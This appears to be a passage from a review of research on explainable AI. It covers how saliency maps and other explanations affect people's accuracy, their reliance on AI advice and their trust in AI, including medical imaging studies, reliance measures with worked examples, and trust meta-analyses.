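Maps were most consistently useful for finding biases in an AI. In two studies, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased AI for sale, although they didn't reject it completely. Results varied across three experiments by Colin and colleagues, in which participants had to predict an AI's answers. Maps helped when the AI relied on a misleading feature of the images and when it told apart two similar kinds of leaf, but they did not help people understand why it kept confusing two similar kinds of fox. Müller suggests that a map shows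 where in an image the AI's evidence is but not what that evidence is. If the AI uses the same part of the animal whether it is right or wrong, the maps for its right and wrong answers are almost identical.

Benefits were rarer when people had to judge the image. Maps did not help people recognise everyday objects, estimate the age of faces or, in most cases, distinguish similar birds or dogs. Two studies reported benefits in classifying images, but against very weak comparisons. Participants in one study chose between four options labelled only "class 1", "class 2" and so on, each with its own map. They had no other clues, so it is unsurprising that they did better than random guessing.

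The main exception was learning. In two studies, people learning to tell similar categories apart were more accurate in a later test if they had seen maps as feedback. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, but two other kinds made their choices worse. Müller concludes that maps can help with an image when the hard part is knowing where to look.

Several other factors also affected the results:

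- **AI accuracy:** When people were judging the AI, maps usually helped more if its answer was wrong. When they were judging the image, maps helped only if the AI was right. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.
- **Image type:** People could use the highlighted regions more easily when a single object defined the category than when the whole scene did. Few studies examined this, and 69% used general collections of images that are easy for most people to classify.
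- **Participants:** At least 62% of the studies recruited laypeople, mostly online, and another 16% did not describe their participants. Only six studies recruited experts in the subject of the images, and only one tested whether expertise changed the effect.
- **Comparison condition:** Maps did worse than extended maps or other explanation types in 19 of 25 studies. But researchers often ran these studies to show off a new method, so they may have chosen tasks that suited it.

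Map quality mattered less than one might expect. For example, people estimated ages equally well with normal and distorted maps, which suggests that the maps had little influence on their answers in that task. A better map would probably not have helped either.

Müller excluded studies that changed the explanation and the AI's advice together. This rule removed the studies in which people had to find a target in an image, even though highlighting seems especially likely to help with that task.

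### Explanations in medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that directly measured decision-making, mostly as diagnostic performance, 23 found an improvement.

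The second figure doesn't show that explanations improved diagnosis, because Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with unaided doctors as well as with doctors who saw only the AI's output. One of their positive examples is an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Ud Din and colleagues present the whole 6-point rise as a benefit, but the map added only 0.8 points, which was not significant. Müller lists the same experiment among those in which maps did not help.

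The two reviews also differ on a breast imaging study by Jungmann and colleagues. Ud Din and colleagues say that accuracy improved. According to Müller, radiologists improved when they saw the maps together with the AI's predictions and confidence scores, but not when they saw the maps alone.

Some of the 34 studies may not have measured diagnostic performance. Ud Din and colleagues counted measures of agreement between clinicians and the AI, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. They also classified 21 of the 51 studies as technical checks or opinion surveys that did not measure whether explanations changed diagnoses. That leaves 30 studies, so at least four of the 34 must be among those 21.

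The median study had only ten clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, a rating they gave automatically to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. They rated only eight as low risk, and three of those give useful evidence about diagnosis:

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Grading brain tumours | Maps added 0.8 points to the AI's advice, which was not significant |
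| 28 clinicians | Diagnosing breast cancer | More detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI-only condition |
| 45 emergency physicians | Reading chest X-rays of real patients | Doctors did not change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's prediction and a heatmap |

The emergency department study had no group that received AI advice without heatmaps, so it can't isolate the effect of the heatmaps. It does show that adding them was not enough to make doctors act on an accurate AI's advice.

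Ud Din and colleagues suggest that example-based explanations, and explanations based on medical concepts such as anatomical landmarks, are more promising than heatmaps. They count counterfactuals as example-based. Their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment with 118 people, who understood and trusted counterfactual images more than two kinds of feature attribution. Those participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. Everyone in the experiment received some explanation, so the results can't show whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation.

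The evidence on explanations based on medical concepts has similar limits. In one study, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to feature attributions for prostate scans. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on concepts. The studies differed in design, so the type of explanation may not be why their results differed.

### Clinicians' trust

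*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of trust among practising clinicians. Five reported that explanations increased trust, two found both increases and decreases, two found no effect and one was inconclusive. The abstract gives three with no effect, apparently because it includes the inconclusive study. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten.

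The five positive studies are weak evidence that explanations increase trust. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe them, none randomly assigned clinicians to see advice with or without an explanation. In the largest, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results easier to understand were more willing to trust and use it. But people who already like a system may describe it as easier to understand. In another study, 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but asking about a change can prompt people to report one they would not otherwise have noticed. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust.

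Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without marks indicating the reason for the advice. The marks had no meaningful effect on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses, so the study is a null result in a count of trust results. But doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnosed more accurately with the marks (p = 0.042), a benefit that such a count leaves out. Radiologists did not improve significantly (p = 0.12), though these two p-values alone don't show that the groups differed.

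### Why the counts look more favourable

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable totals. It included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, and it counted an effect of explanations only where researchers had examined explanations as a separate factor.

| Review | Outcome | Better or higher | Mixed | No effect | Worse or lower |
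|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | Decision-making | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Performance | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Trust or confidence | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Trust | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Trust and related attitudes | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |

The share of positive results for performance falls from 68% to 38%. The reviews also differ in scope, since Jackson and colleagues did not limit theirs to medical images, and 13 studies are too few for a precise percentage. Their five improvements against two declines are also weak evidence of a benefit, because if improvements and declines were equally likely, seven results would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. Still, a drop is what one would expect if small studies and the benefit of the AI's advice had inflated the 68% figure.

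Small studies can inflate a count of positive results if researchers or journals favour significant findings, because the published ones will mostly be those in which chance exaggerated the benefit. Clinicians' ratings can also inflate the count when a study has no formal comparison condition, as was the case for twenty studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. If clinicians in such a study rate a heatmap highly for trustworthiness, reviewers may count that as a positive effect on trust, although nobody measured trust without the heatmap.

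Even an accurate count of results could make explanations look much more helpful than they are on average. Individual results varied around Haag's average of 0.09 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. If they were normally distributed, about 60% would favour explanations. A reviewer could then correctly report that most studies favoured explanations, even though the average gain was only about one percentage point.

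### What experiments with doctors add

Experiments with doctors can test whether results from online workers also hold for people who know the subject. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to classify 16 images as melanomas or harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. In a second phase, they also saw an explanation that named the features dermatologists look for and marked where they appeared in the same images.

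Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Scores rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Judging by the published intervals, the gain is about 0.24 standard deviations of the dermatologists' scores. This is larger than Haag's average but well within the range estimated from Haag's data for a new system.

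Chanda and colleagues compared AI support with and without explanations, which many medical studies do not do. But the explanations always came second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images again. A control group that saw the same images twice without explanations would have separated the two effects. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were also more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's advice alone, so the positive results among specialists are not limited to dermatology.

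However, explanations don't reliably protect specialists from bad advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, didn't make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the failure was not simply due to a poor method of generating them.

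Doctors' expertise may still change how useful an explanation is. In two studies covered by Jackson and colleagues, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. This may be because experts can check an explanation against what they know, while laypeople have to take it on trust. One study is not enough to show that explanations help experts more, but it is a reason not to assume that average results from online workers apply to specialists.

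Larger experiments could settle the question, but recruiting doctors is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 780 doctors divided between two groups. They would need about 200 if each doctor worked in both conditions and doctors' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, but they would also have to vary the order of the conditions and use different images in each.

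## Effects of explanations on reliance

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish overreliance from underreliance, so the researchers who tested heatmaps on mammograms had to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong. Other experiments measure reliance differently, and the same explanation can look helpful on one measure and harmful on another.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures need only the person's final answers:

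Agreement = final answers that match the AI's / all cases

Agreement doesn't show whether the AI was right, so researchers who want to tell good reliance from bad split the cases:

Overreliance = wrong advice followed / wrong advice given

Underreliance = correct advice rejected / correct advice given

People who end up with the AI's answer may have reached it on their own. To find out, many researchers use a two-stage design, in which people answer first, then see the advice and can change their answer:

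Switching = answers changed to the AI's / first answers that differed from the AI's

In 2023, Schemmer and a partly different team proposed two measures that also take account of whether the AI was right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, define them as follows:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / wrong first answers that met correct advice

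Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / correct first answers that met wrong advice

Higher is better on both measures, but they should be read together, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

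If someone values a house at $200,000, sees the AI's estimate of $240,000 and settles on $230,000, the weight is 0.75. Like agreement, this weight doesn't show whether the person was right to move towards the AI's estimate.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) points out two drawbacks of two-stage designs. People may stick to their first answer because they have already given it, and many real decisions have no separate first answer.

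### When accuracy hides a change in reliance

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. Without an explanation, people accept 85% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With one, they accept 88% and 62%. Their accuracy is

Accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of correct advice that people accept and b is the share of wrong advice that they accept.

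Without the explanation: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78

With the explanation: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.78

Over 1,000 cases, the explanation leads people to accept 24 more pieces of correct advice and 24 more pieces of wrong advice. Accuracy stays the same because correct advice is four times as common, so a 3-point rise in its acceptance rate offsets a 12-point rise for wrong advice. Measuring only accuracy would miss that people have become worse at telling good advice from bad, with the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinking from 35 points to 26.

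Schoeffer and colleagues suggest comparing people with someone who accepts advice just as often but can't tell when it is right. That person would score 66.8% when matched to people without the explanation and 69.7% when matched to people with it. People's own judgement therefore adds about 11 points without the explanation and only 8 with it. They make 220 mistakes per 1,000 cases either way, but the number they share with the AI rises from 100 to 124 with the explanation, which is worse if their main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

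Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at judging advice. If an explanation made people 5 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, their accuracy would go from 78% to 81%, because most of the advice is right.

For the same reason, the pooled accuracy gain of about one percentage point that Haag found doesn't show how reliance changed. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would gain one point if they accepted 4 percentage points more of its correct advice and 11 more of its wrong advice. They would gain the same if they accepted 5 percentage points less of its wrong advice and just as much of its correct advice. A hospital would probably worry about the first change, because people would be accepting more wrong advice, and welcome the second.

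### One behaviour, several numbers

Now suppose that the people in this example had answered all 1,000 cases before seeing the advice. Of the 800 cases where the AI was right, they first got 600 right and 200 wrong. Of the 200 where it was wrong, they first got 120 right and 80 wrong. If nobody changes an answer that already matches the AI's, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | Change (points) |
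|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 78.0 | 82.8 | +4.8 |
| Switching | 31.3 | 46.3 | +15.0 |
| Overreliance | 50.0 | 62.0 | +12.0 |
| Underreliance | 15.0 | 12.0 | −3.0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 40.0 | 52.0 | +12.0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 83.3 | 63.3 | −20.0 |

Without the explanation, people end up with the AI's wrong answer in 100 cases, but in 80 of them they had already given that answer themselves, so the advice misled them in only 20. Overreliance is therefore 50% if measured by final answers, but 17% if measured by how often people gave up a correct answer that the AI contradicted (20 of 120). A third definition, from the list of formulas in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), divides those 20 cases by all 320 in which the person and the AI first disagreed, which gives 6%.

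The explanation raises overreliance by 12, 20 and 7.5 points under these three definitions, although all three figures are calculated from the same behaviour. A meta-analysis that pooled them as "overreliance" would show heterogeneity partly caused by the choice of formula. Converting the results to Hedges' g would put them on one scale, but they would still describe different sets of cases.

### What reviews of reliance find

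*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 71 papers from 2018 to 2023. The most common measure of reliance was agreement with the AI, used in 29 papers, followed by weight of advice (12), switching (11), questionnaires (10) and accuracy (7). Only two papers used the pair of measures that Schemmer's team had proposed. In about half of the papers (36), participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In some experiments the AI was always right, so overreliance could not be measured.

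Raees and Papangelis searched for papers up to December 2025 and included only those that objectively measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. They excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. This selection favors the papers most likely to separate reliance on correct advice from reliance on wrong advice, so the 22 included papers can't show how common that separation is in the field as a whole.

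Even these 22 papers used 13 different objective measures:

| Measure | Papers (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switching | 8 |

According to the review's list of the measures each paper used, 17 papers measured how people responded to both correct and wrong advice, four measured only overreliance, and one measured neither directly. The results are hard to combine because the papers reported different measures. Thirteen reported overreliance and ten reported relative AI reliance, but only two reported both.

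Many of the 22 papers also tested something other than explanations, such as second opinions or time pressure. Across all interventions, Raees and Papangelis count seven papers with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. Their summary lists explanations based on features or examples under "no effect", but this is a tally of a few papers' conclusions, with the usual problems of vote counting.

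Eckhardt and colleagues invited other researchers to systematically study how explainability affects reliance, but there still seems to be no meta-analysis of its effect on overreliance or underreliance. Researchers could make one much easier by publishing a small table for each group of participants. In a two-stage experiment with yes-or-no answers, the participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. If the table showed how often each combination occurred, readers could use it to calculate every measure in the worked example.

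### Explanations that made people accept more advice

The usual evidence that explanations make people less critical is a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on product reviews and law-school admission questions. In some versions, the AI explained its second most likely answer as well as its first, to give people a reason for doubt.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, except on book reviews, where explanations helped people catch its errors. Average accuracy barely changed, but overreliance could still have increased considerably. On beer reviews, where the AI was right 84% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in acceptance of correct advice would offset a rise of about 5 points in acceptance of wrong advice.

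### Explanations that made checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the task was, how easy the explanation was to understand and how much a correct answer paid.

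Their theory is that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of accepting a wrong answer, and follow it blindly if checking costs too much. In a simple version, a person checks only if

c < q × B

where c is the cost of checking, q is the chance that the AI is wrong and B is what the person gains from a correct answer.

Suppose a person is solving a maze with help from an AI that is wrong one time in five. A correct answer earns 20 cents, and the person values their time at $12 an hour. Checking the AI's answer is then worth at most 4 cents, or 12 seconds of their time. If they can solve the maze in 8 seconds, they will check anyway, and an explanation makes little difference. If solving it takes a minute, they will follow the AI. But if an explanation draws the AI's route on the maze, they may need only 10 seconds to see whether it runs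 through a wall, so they will check and catch any error. Raising the reward to $1.50 would have the same effect without an explanation, because checking would then be worth up to 90 seconds.

The results fitted the theory. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with explanations more often when better performance paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make the AI's output much easier to check.

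This could explain the difference from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A drawn route lets people test the AI's answer directly, whereas people shown highlighted words in a beer review still have to read the review to know whether it is positive. The highlights may even make wrong advice more convincing by pointing to the few words that support it. But the two teams also used different tasks and AI systems, so ease of checking may not be the only reason their results differ.

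The maze is also an unusually favourable case, because people can check the AI's answer by looking for a wall. Many decisions offer no such check. A judge, for example, cannot use an explanation to confirm at a hearing that a defendant will reoffend. Raees and Papangelis also code Vasconcelos and colleagues as one of four teams that measured overreliance but not underreliance, so their main measure does not show whether people also became better or worse at accepting correct advice.

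### Which result is typical?

The reviews show that explanations can increase or reduce overreliance, but not how often each happens or how large the average effect is. Casolin and colleagues write that explanations typically increase overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis write that researchers have often reported this, but neither team counted the experiments that found the opposite. The 22 papers in the 2026 review include the maze experiments but not the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so even a careful count of those papers' results would omit the best-known evidence for one side.

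Several other experiments suggest that explanations make people accept more correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, explanations that gave written reasons reduced underreliance (p = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (p = 0.13). These two p-values don't show that written reasons work better than highlighting. When Schemmer's team tested feature attributions on hotel reviews in 2023, people who saw explanations more often corrected a wrong first answer after correct advice. They were not significantly better or worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

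*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations in ordinary language:

| | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9 | 74.6 | 0.007 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0 | 37.7 | 0.515 |

Only the improvement is significant, but according to the paper, this contrast is not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The published odds ratios support this caution. Explanations multiplied the odds of following correct advice by 1.26 and the odds of failing to override wrong advice by about 1.10, and the difference between these two effects is well within chance (z of about 0.85). The explanations may simply have made people more willing to accept any advice.

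Experiments of this kind are much better at detecting changes in how people respond to correct advice than to wrong advice, because they contain more correct advice. If two groups of 100 people use an AI that is right 80% of the time, and each person judges 30 cases, each group responds to correct advice 2,400 times and to wrong advice 600 times. At the worked example's acceptance rates for people without explanations, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 2 percentage points for correct advice and nearly 6 for wrong advice. Both margins would be wider in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If an explanation raised acceptance of all advice by 4 points, the results would usually show a statistically significant gain on correct advice and no significant harm on wrong advice.

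Other results point to more overreliance with explanations. Casolin and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people to see AI advice alone, or with feature attributions, examples or both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance. Those with examples were associated with following more wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. Cabitza and colleagues compared AI support with and without explanations in four of their earlier studies and found that people given explanations were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. By contrast, Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice about mushrooms.

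Explanations seem to increase people's acceptance of AI advice more often than they make people more selective about it. This judgement is based on a handful of experiments that were not selected systematically, and it could change if more researchers tested explanations that make an answer easy to check.

The same explanation may reduce overreliance in one way and increase it in another. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's advice and showed some of them feature attributions. People who found the AI more transparent were directly less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct answers. The researchers randomised the explanations but not these attitudes,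 so the experiment can't establish that trust caused the overreliance. People already inclined to follow the AI may also have been more inclined to trust it.

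## Explainability and trust in AI

Developers often explain an AI's output because they expect explanations to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, selected from 1,305 records, and found that people tend to trust an AI more when it is more explainable, with an average correlation of about 0.20.

### What a correlation of 0.20 means

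Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.20 would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's trust. If we split people into two equal groups by how explainable their AI was, about 56% of the group with the more explainable AI would have above-median trust, compared with 44% of the other group.

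Atf and Lewis call the correlation between explainability and trust moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, and "weak" seems more accurate. They give three values for it (0.204, 0.196 and 0.194), but the differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

The results varied a lot between studies, with an I² of 78%. The spread of true correlations this implies depends on the size of the studies. If a typical study had 100 participants, the sampling variance of its correlation would be (1 − 0.20²)²/99, or about 0.009. The true correlations would then have a standard deviation of about 0.18, and a new study's true correlation could plausibly be between −0.16 and 0.56. With 300 participants per study, the range would be −0.01 to 0.41. Atf and Lewis did not test any moderators, so we can't tell from their results which tasks, systems or explanations account for the differences.

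It is also unclear what went into the average. Atf and Lewis set a rule excluding studies without statistics, but while 60 of their 90 studies used questionnaires, 30 used interviews or observation. An interview study can produce numbers, for example if researchers count how many people mention trusting the AI. But the paper doesn't explain how such results became correlations, and it doesn't list the 90 studies, so nobody else can check.

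These 30 studies could matter a great deal. If all studies had equal weight, the questionnaire studies would average 0.10 if the interview and observation studies averaged 0.40, and 0.30 if those interview and observation studies averaged zero.

### Perceived explainability and added explanations

Researchers can study explainability and trust in two ways. In a survey, they ask people how well they understand an AI's reasons and how much they trust it, then correlate the answers. In an experiment, they show an explanation to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's trust with the other participants'.

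*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a result of the first kind. In a study of autonomous drones, people who found the AI more explainable also trusted the engineers behind it more. This is a link between two opinions, so like the survey of physicians in Taiwan, it doesn't show that explanations have any effect. People who like technology, for instance, may rate everything about an AI higher.

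People's liking for technology could by itself produce a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable they find an AI and how much they trust it. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI. In eight of those studies, trust in AI had an average correlation of 0.65 with attitude to technology in general. If that attitude also had a correlation of 0.3 with perceived explainability, a modest figure assumed here for illustration, then explainability and trust would have a correlation of 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.20, even if neither affected the other.

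Random assignment removes this problem, but an experiment estimates the average effect of showing people an explanation, including those who ignore or misunderstand it. If only four in ten participants read the explanation, its average effect will be less than half the effect on those who read it. Well-designed surveys and experiments can therefore produce different results.

A meta-analysis can still put both results on the same scale. With two groups of equal size, a difference of d standard deviations converts to a correlation by

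r = d / √(d² + 4)

Suppose an explanation raises average trust from 4.3 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then d is 0.42 and r is 0.20. A survey in which nobody received an extra explanation might also find a correlation of 0.20 between perceived explainability and trust. The average of the two results is 0.20, but it is neither the effect of adding an explanation nor a pure measure of how perceived explainability correlates with trust. Atf and Lewis don't say how they combined studies with different designs, so a developer can't use their 0.20 to estimate how much trust an explanation would add.

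### Transparency compared with performance

Older meta-analyses looked more broadly at what makes people trust machines. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled ten papers with correlations and eleven with experimental comparisons. The average correlation between trust and all the factors studied was 0.26, and the average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations. The second figure looks much larger mainly because it is on a different scale. Converted with the formula above, it is a correlation of about 0.33.

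Both averages combine factors as different as a robot's failure rate, its personality and the makeup of the team, so neither shows how much any one of them affects trust. Hancock and colleagues found that trust was most strongly linked to the robot's performance, with a correlation of 0.34 from five studies and an experimental effect of 0.71 from only two. They had no separate estimate for transparency.

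*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work from robots to automation in general. Across all factors, the average effect on trust was 0.48 standard deviations in 30 studies, and the average correlation with trust was 0.34 in 16 studies. For features of the automation itself, the average effect was 0.53 and the average correlation was 0.41. These figures combine all such features, so they don't show how transparency compares with reliability. Kaplan and colleagues later did a similar meta-analysis for AI. According to Yu, it sorts influences on trust by whether they concern the AI, the person or the context.

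The meta-analysis in the thesis, which Yu did with two co-authors, compares transparency with performance directly. It covers articles published up to April 2023, before there was much research on generative AI. "Transparency" means how apparent the AI's rules and logic are, and experiments that add explanations or compare types of explanation count as tests of it. "Performance" includes accuracy and reliability, but also how useful people think the AI is.

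Yu corrected the correlations for measurement error, using

ρ = r / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Noisy questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. Correcting for this raised the correlation between trust and attitude to technology from 0.58 to 0.65. The correlation between trust and transparency rose only from 0.25 to 0.26, partly because Yu treated any variable that researchers had manipulated as perfectly measured.

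| Meta-analysis | Transparency or explainability | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, correlations | No separate estimate | 0.34 (5 studies) |
| Hancock and colleagues, experiments (converted to r) | No separate estimate | 0.33 (2 studies) |
| Yu, all studies | 0.26 (66 studies) | 0.24 (68 studies) |
| Yu, correlational studies | 0.47 (5 studies) | 0.36 (38 studies) |
| Yu, experimental studies | 0.25 (61 studies) | 0.15 (29 studies) |
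| Atf and Lewis | About 0.20 (90 studies) | Not studied |

In Yu's experimental studies, transparency matters more than performance, at 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) compared with 0.15 (0.09 to 0.20). Across all of Yu's studies, the two seem about equally important, but more than half of the results for performance come from correlational studies, compared with only five of the 66 for transparency, and correlational studies tend to give higher figures.

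The size of an experimental effect depends on which versions of a system researchers compare, so this result doesn't mean that people care more about an AI's reasons than about whether it is right. Adding an explanation is an obvious change, but a difference in accuracy may be much harder to notice. Over 30 cases, an AI that is right 80% of the time makes about six errors and one that is right 90% of the time makes about three, and users will see those errors only if someone tells them the correct answers. An experiment that compared accuracies of 50% and 95% could easily reverse the ranking.

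The experimental figures may also include ordinary correlations. Yu lists 19 "experimental" results for people's previous experience with AI, which researchers can't normally assign at random, so the label seems to describe the whole study rather than the variable. Some of the 61 results for transparency could come from experiments in which researchers randomised something else and only asked people how transparent the AI seemed.

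With those reservations, Yu's estimate of 0.25 converts to an effect of about half a standard deviation on trust. Haag's estimate for the effect of explanations on accuracy was 0.09, with an upper limit of 0.16. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because they come from different experiments and Yu defines transparency more broadly than Haag defines an explanation. But even if the true effect on trust were half as large, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, it would be above the top of Haag's interval. Explanations probably affect people's trust in an AI more than they improve the accuracy of decisions made with it.

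Yu's averages may be too high. The meta-analysis included 104 articles and left out 67 because they lacked usable statistics. Papers often give full figures for the effects they found and only briefly mention those they did not find, so the excluded results may be weaker on average than the included ones.

### What people mean when they report trust

Abramson and colleagues reviewed 33 papers from January 2023 to June 2025 on how the design of AI systems influences trust. Twenty of these papers studied explanations, while five studied human-like appearance, the next most common feature. Part of the reason for this gap may be that the search terms included "trust in explainability" and "explainable AI" but no equivalent phrases for human-like appearance.

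The 20 papers had mixed results. Some found that explanations increased trust, particularly when heatmaps helped people follow an AI's reasoning on complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations did not increase trust, slowed people down or required more mental effort, especially when people saw several types at once. Reviews of clinicians' trust had similarly mixed results. These findings are compatible with a positive average, because Yu's figures also imply wide variation. If the true correlations for transparency follow a normal distribution, about one in ten is negative and many of the others are too small for a typical experiment to detect.

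Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define and measure trust. Twelve of the 33 papers gave no definition, and the other 21 took theirs from nine different sources. The two most common definitions are:

- **Trust as an attitude:** the belief that the AI will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. This definition comes from research on automation by Lee and See.
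- **Trust as willingness:** being prepared to be vulnerable to the AI's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control it. This definition comes from research on organisations by Mayer and colleagues.

A patient could believe that an AI would probably diagnose their illness correctly and still be unwilling to let it choose their treatment without a doctor. An explanation might strengthen that belief without making the patient more willing, so two experiments could test the same explanation and reach different conclusions about whether it increased trust if one measured belief and the other measured willingness.

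Most researchers also measure trust only by asking people how much they trust the system. In the review by Abramson and colleagues, 24 of the 33 papers relied entirely on self-reports, seven combined them with another measure, and two used only behaviour. Hancock and colleagues noted in 2011 that researchers measured trust in robots almost entirely by asking people once, after they had interacted with the robot. A single rating can't show whether trust lasts after someone has seen the system fail. Two papers in Abramson and colleagues' review examined this, and both found that trust could recover fairly quickly if the AI performed well after an error.

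People's stated trust in AI is only loosely related to their behaviour. Yu found an average correlation of 0.26 (0.04 to 0.48) between trust as an attitude and trusting behaviour, such as following an AI's suggestions. If an explanation raised stated trust by half a standard deviation, and behaviour changed in line with that correlation, the change in behaviour would be only about 0.13 standard deviations. Performance was also less strongly linked to trusting behaviour (0.14) than to stated trust (0.28). Questionnaires can therefore overstate how much a design change affects behaviour.

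### When more trust helps

Even a real increase in trust is not a benefit in itself. Suppose a person gets 70% of cases right alone and follows an AI's advice in a share s of cases, chosen without any idea of when the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the person's accuracy is

Accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × 0.70

An explanation that makes people follow an AI more often can help or harm them, depending on the AI's accuracy. If people are right in 70% of the cases where they don't follow the AI, and an explanation leads them to follow it in 80% of cases instead of 40%, their accuracy rises from 78% to 86% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but falls from 62% to 54% with one that is right 50% of the time.

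Hancock and colleagues give an example of distrust that may have been justified. The US military sent an armed robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because they didn't trust it to work safely. Technical faults had caused it to move unexpectedly. A persuasive explanation of how the robot worked might have increased the soldiers' trust, but it wouldn't have fixed the faults.

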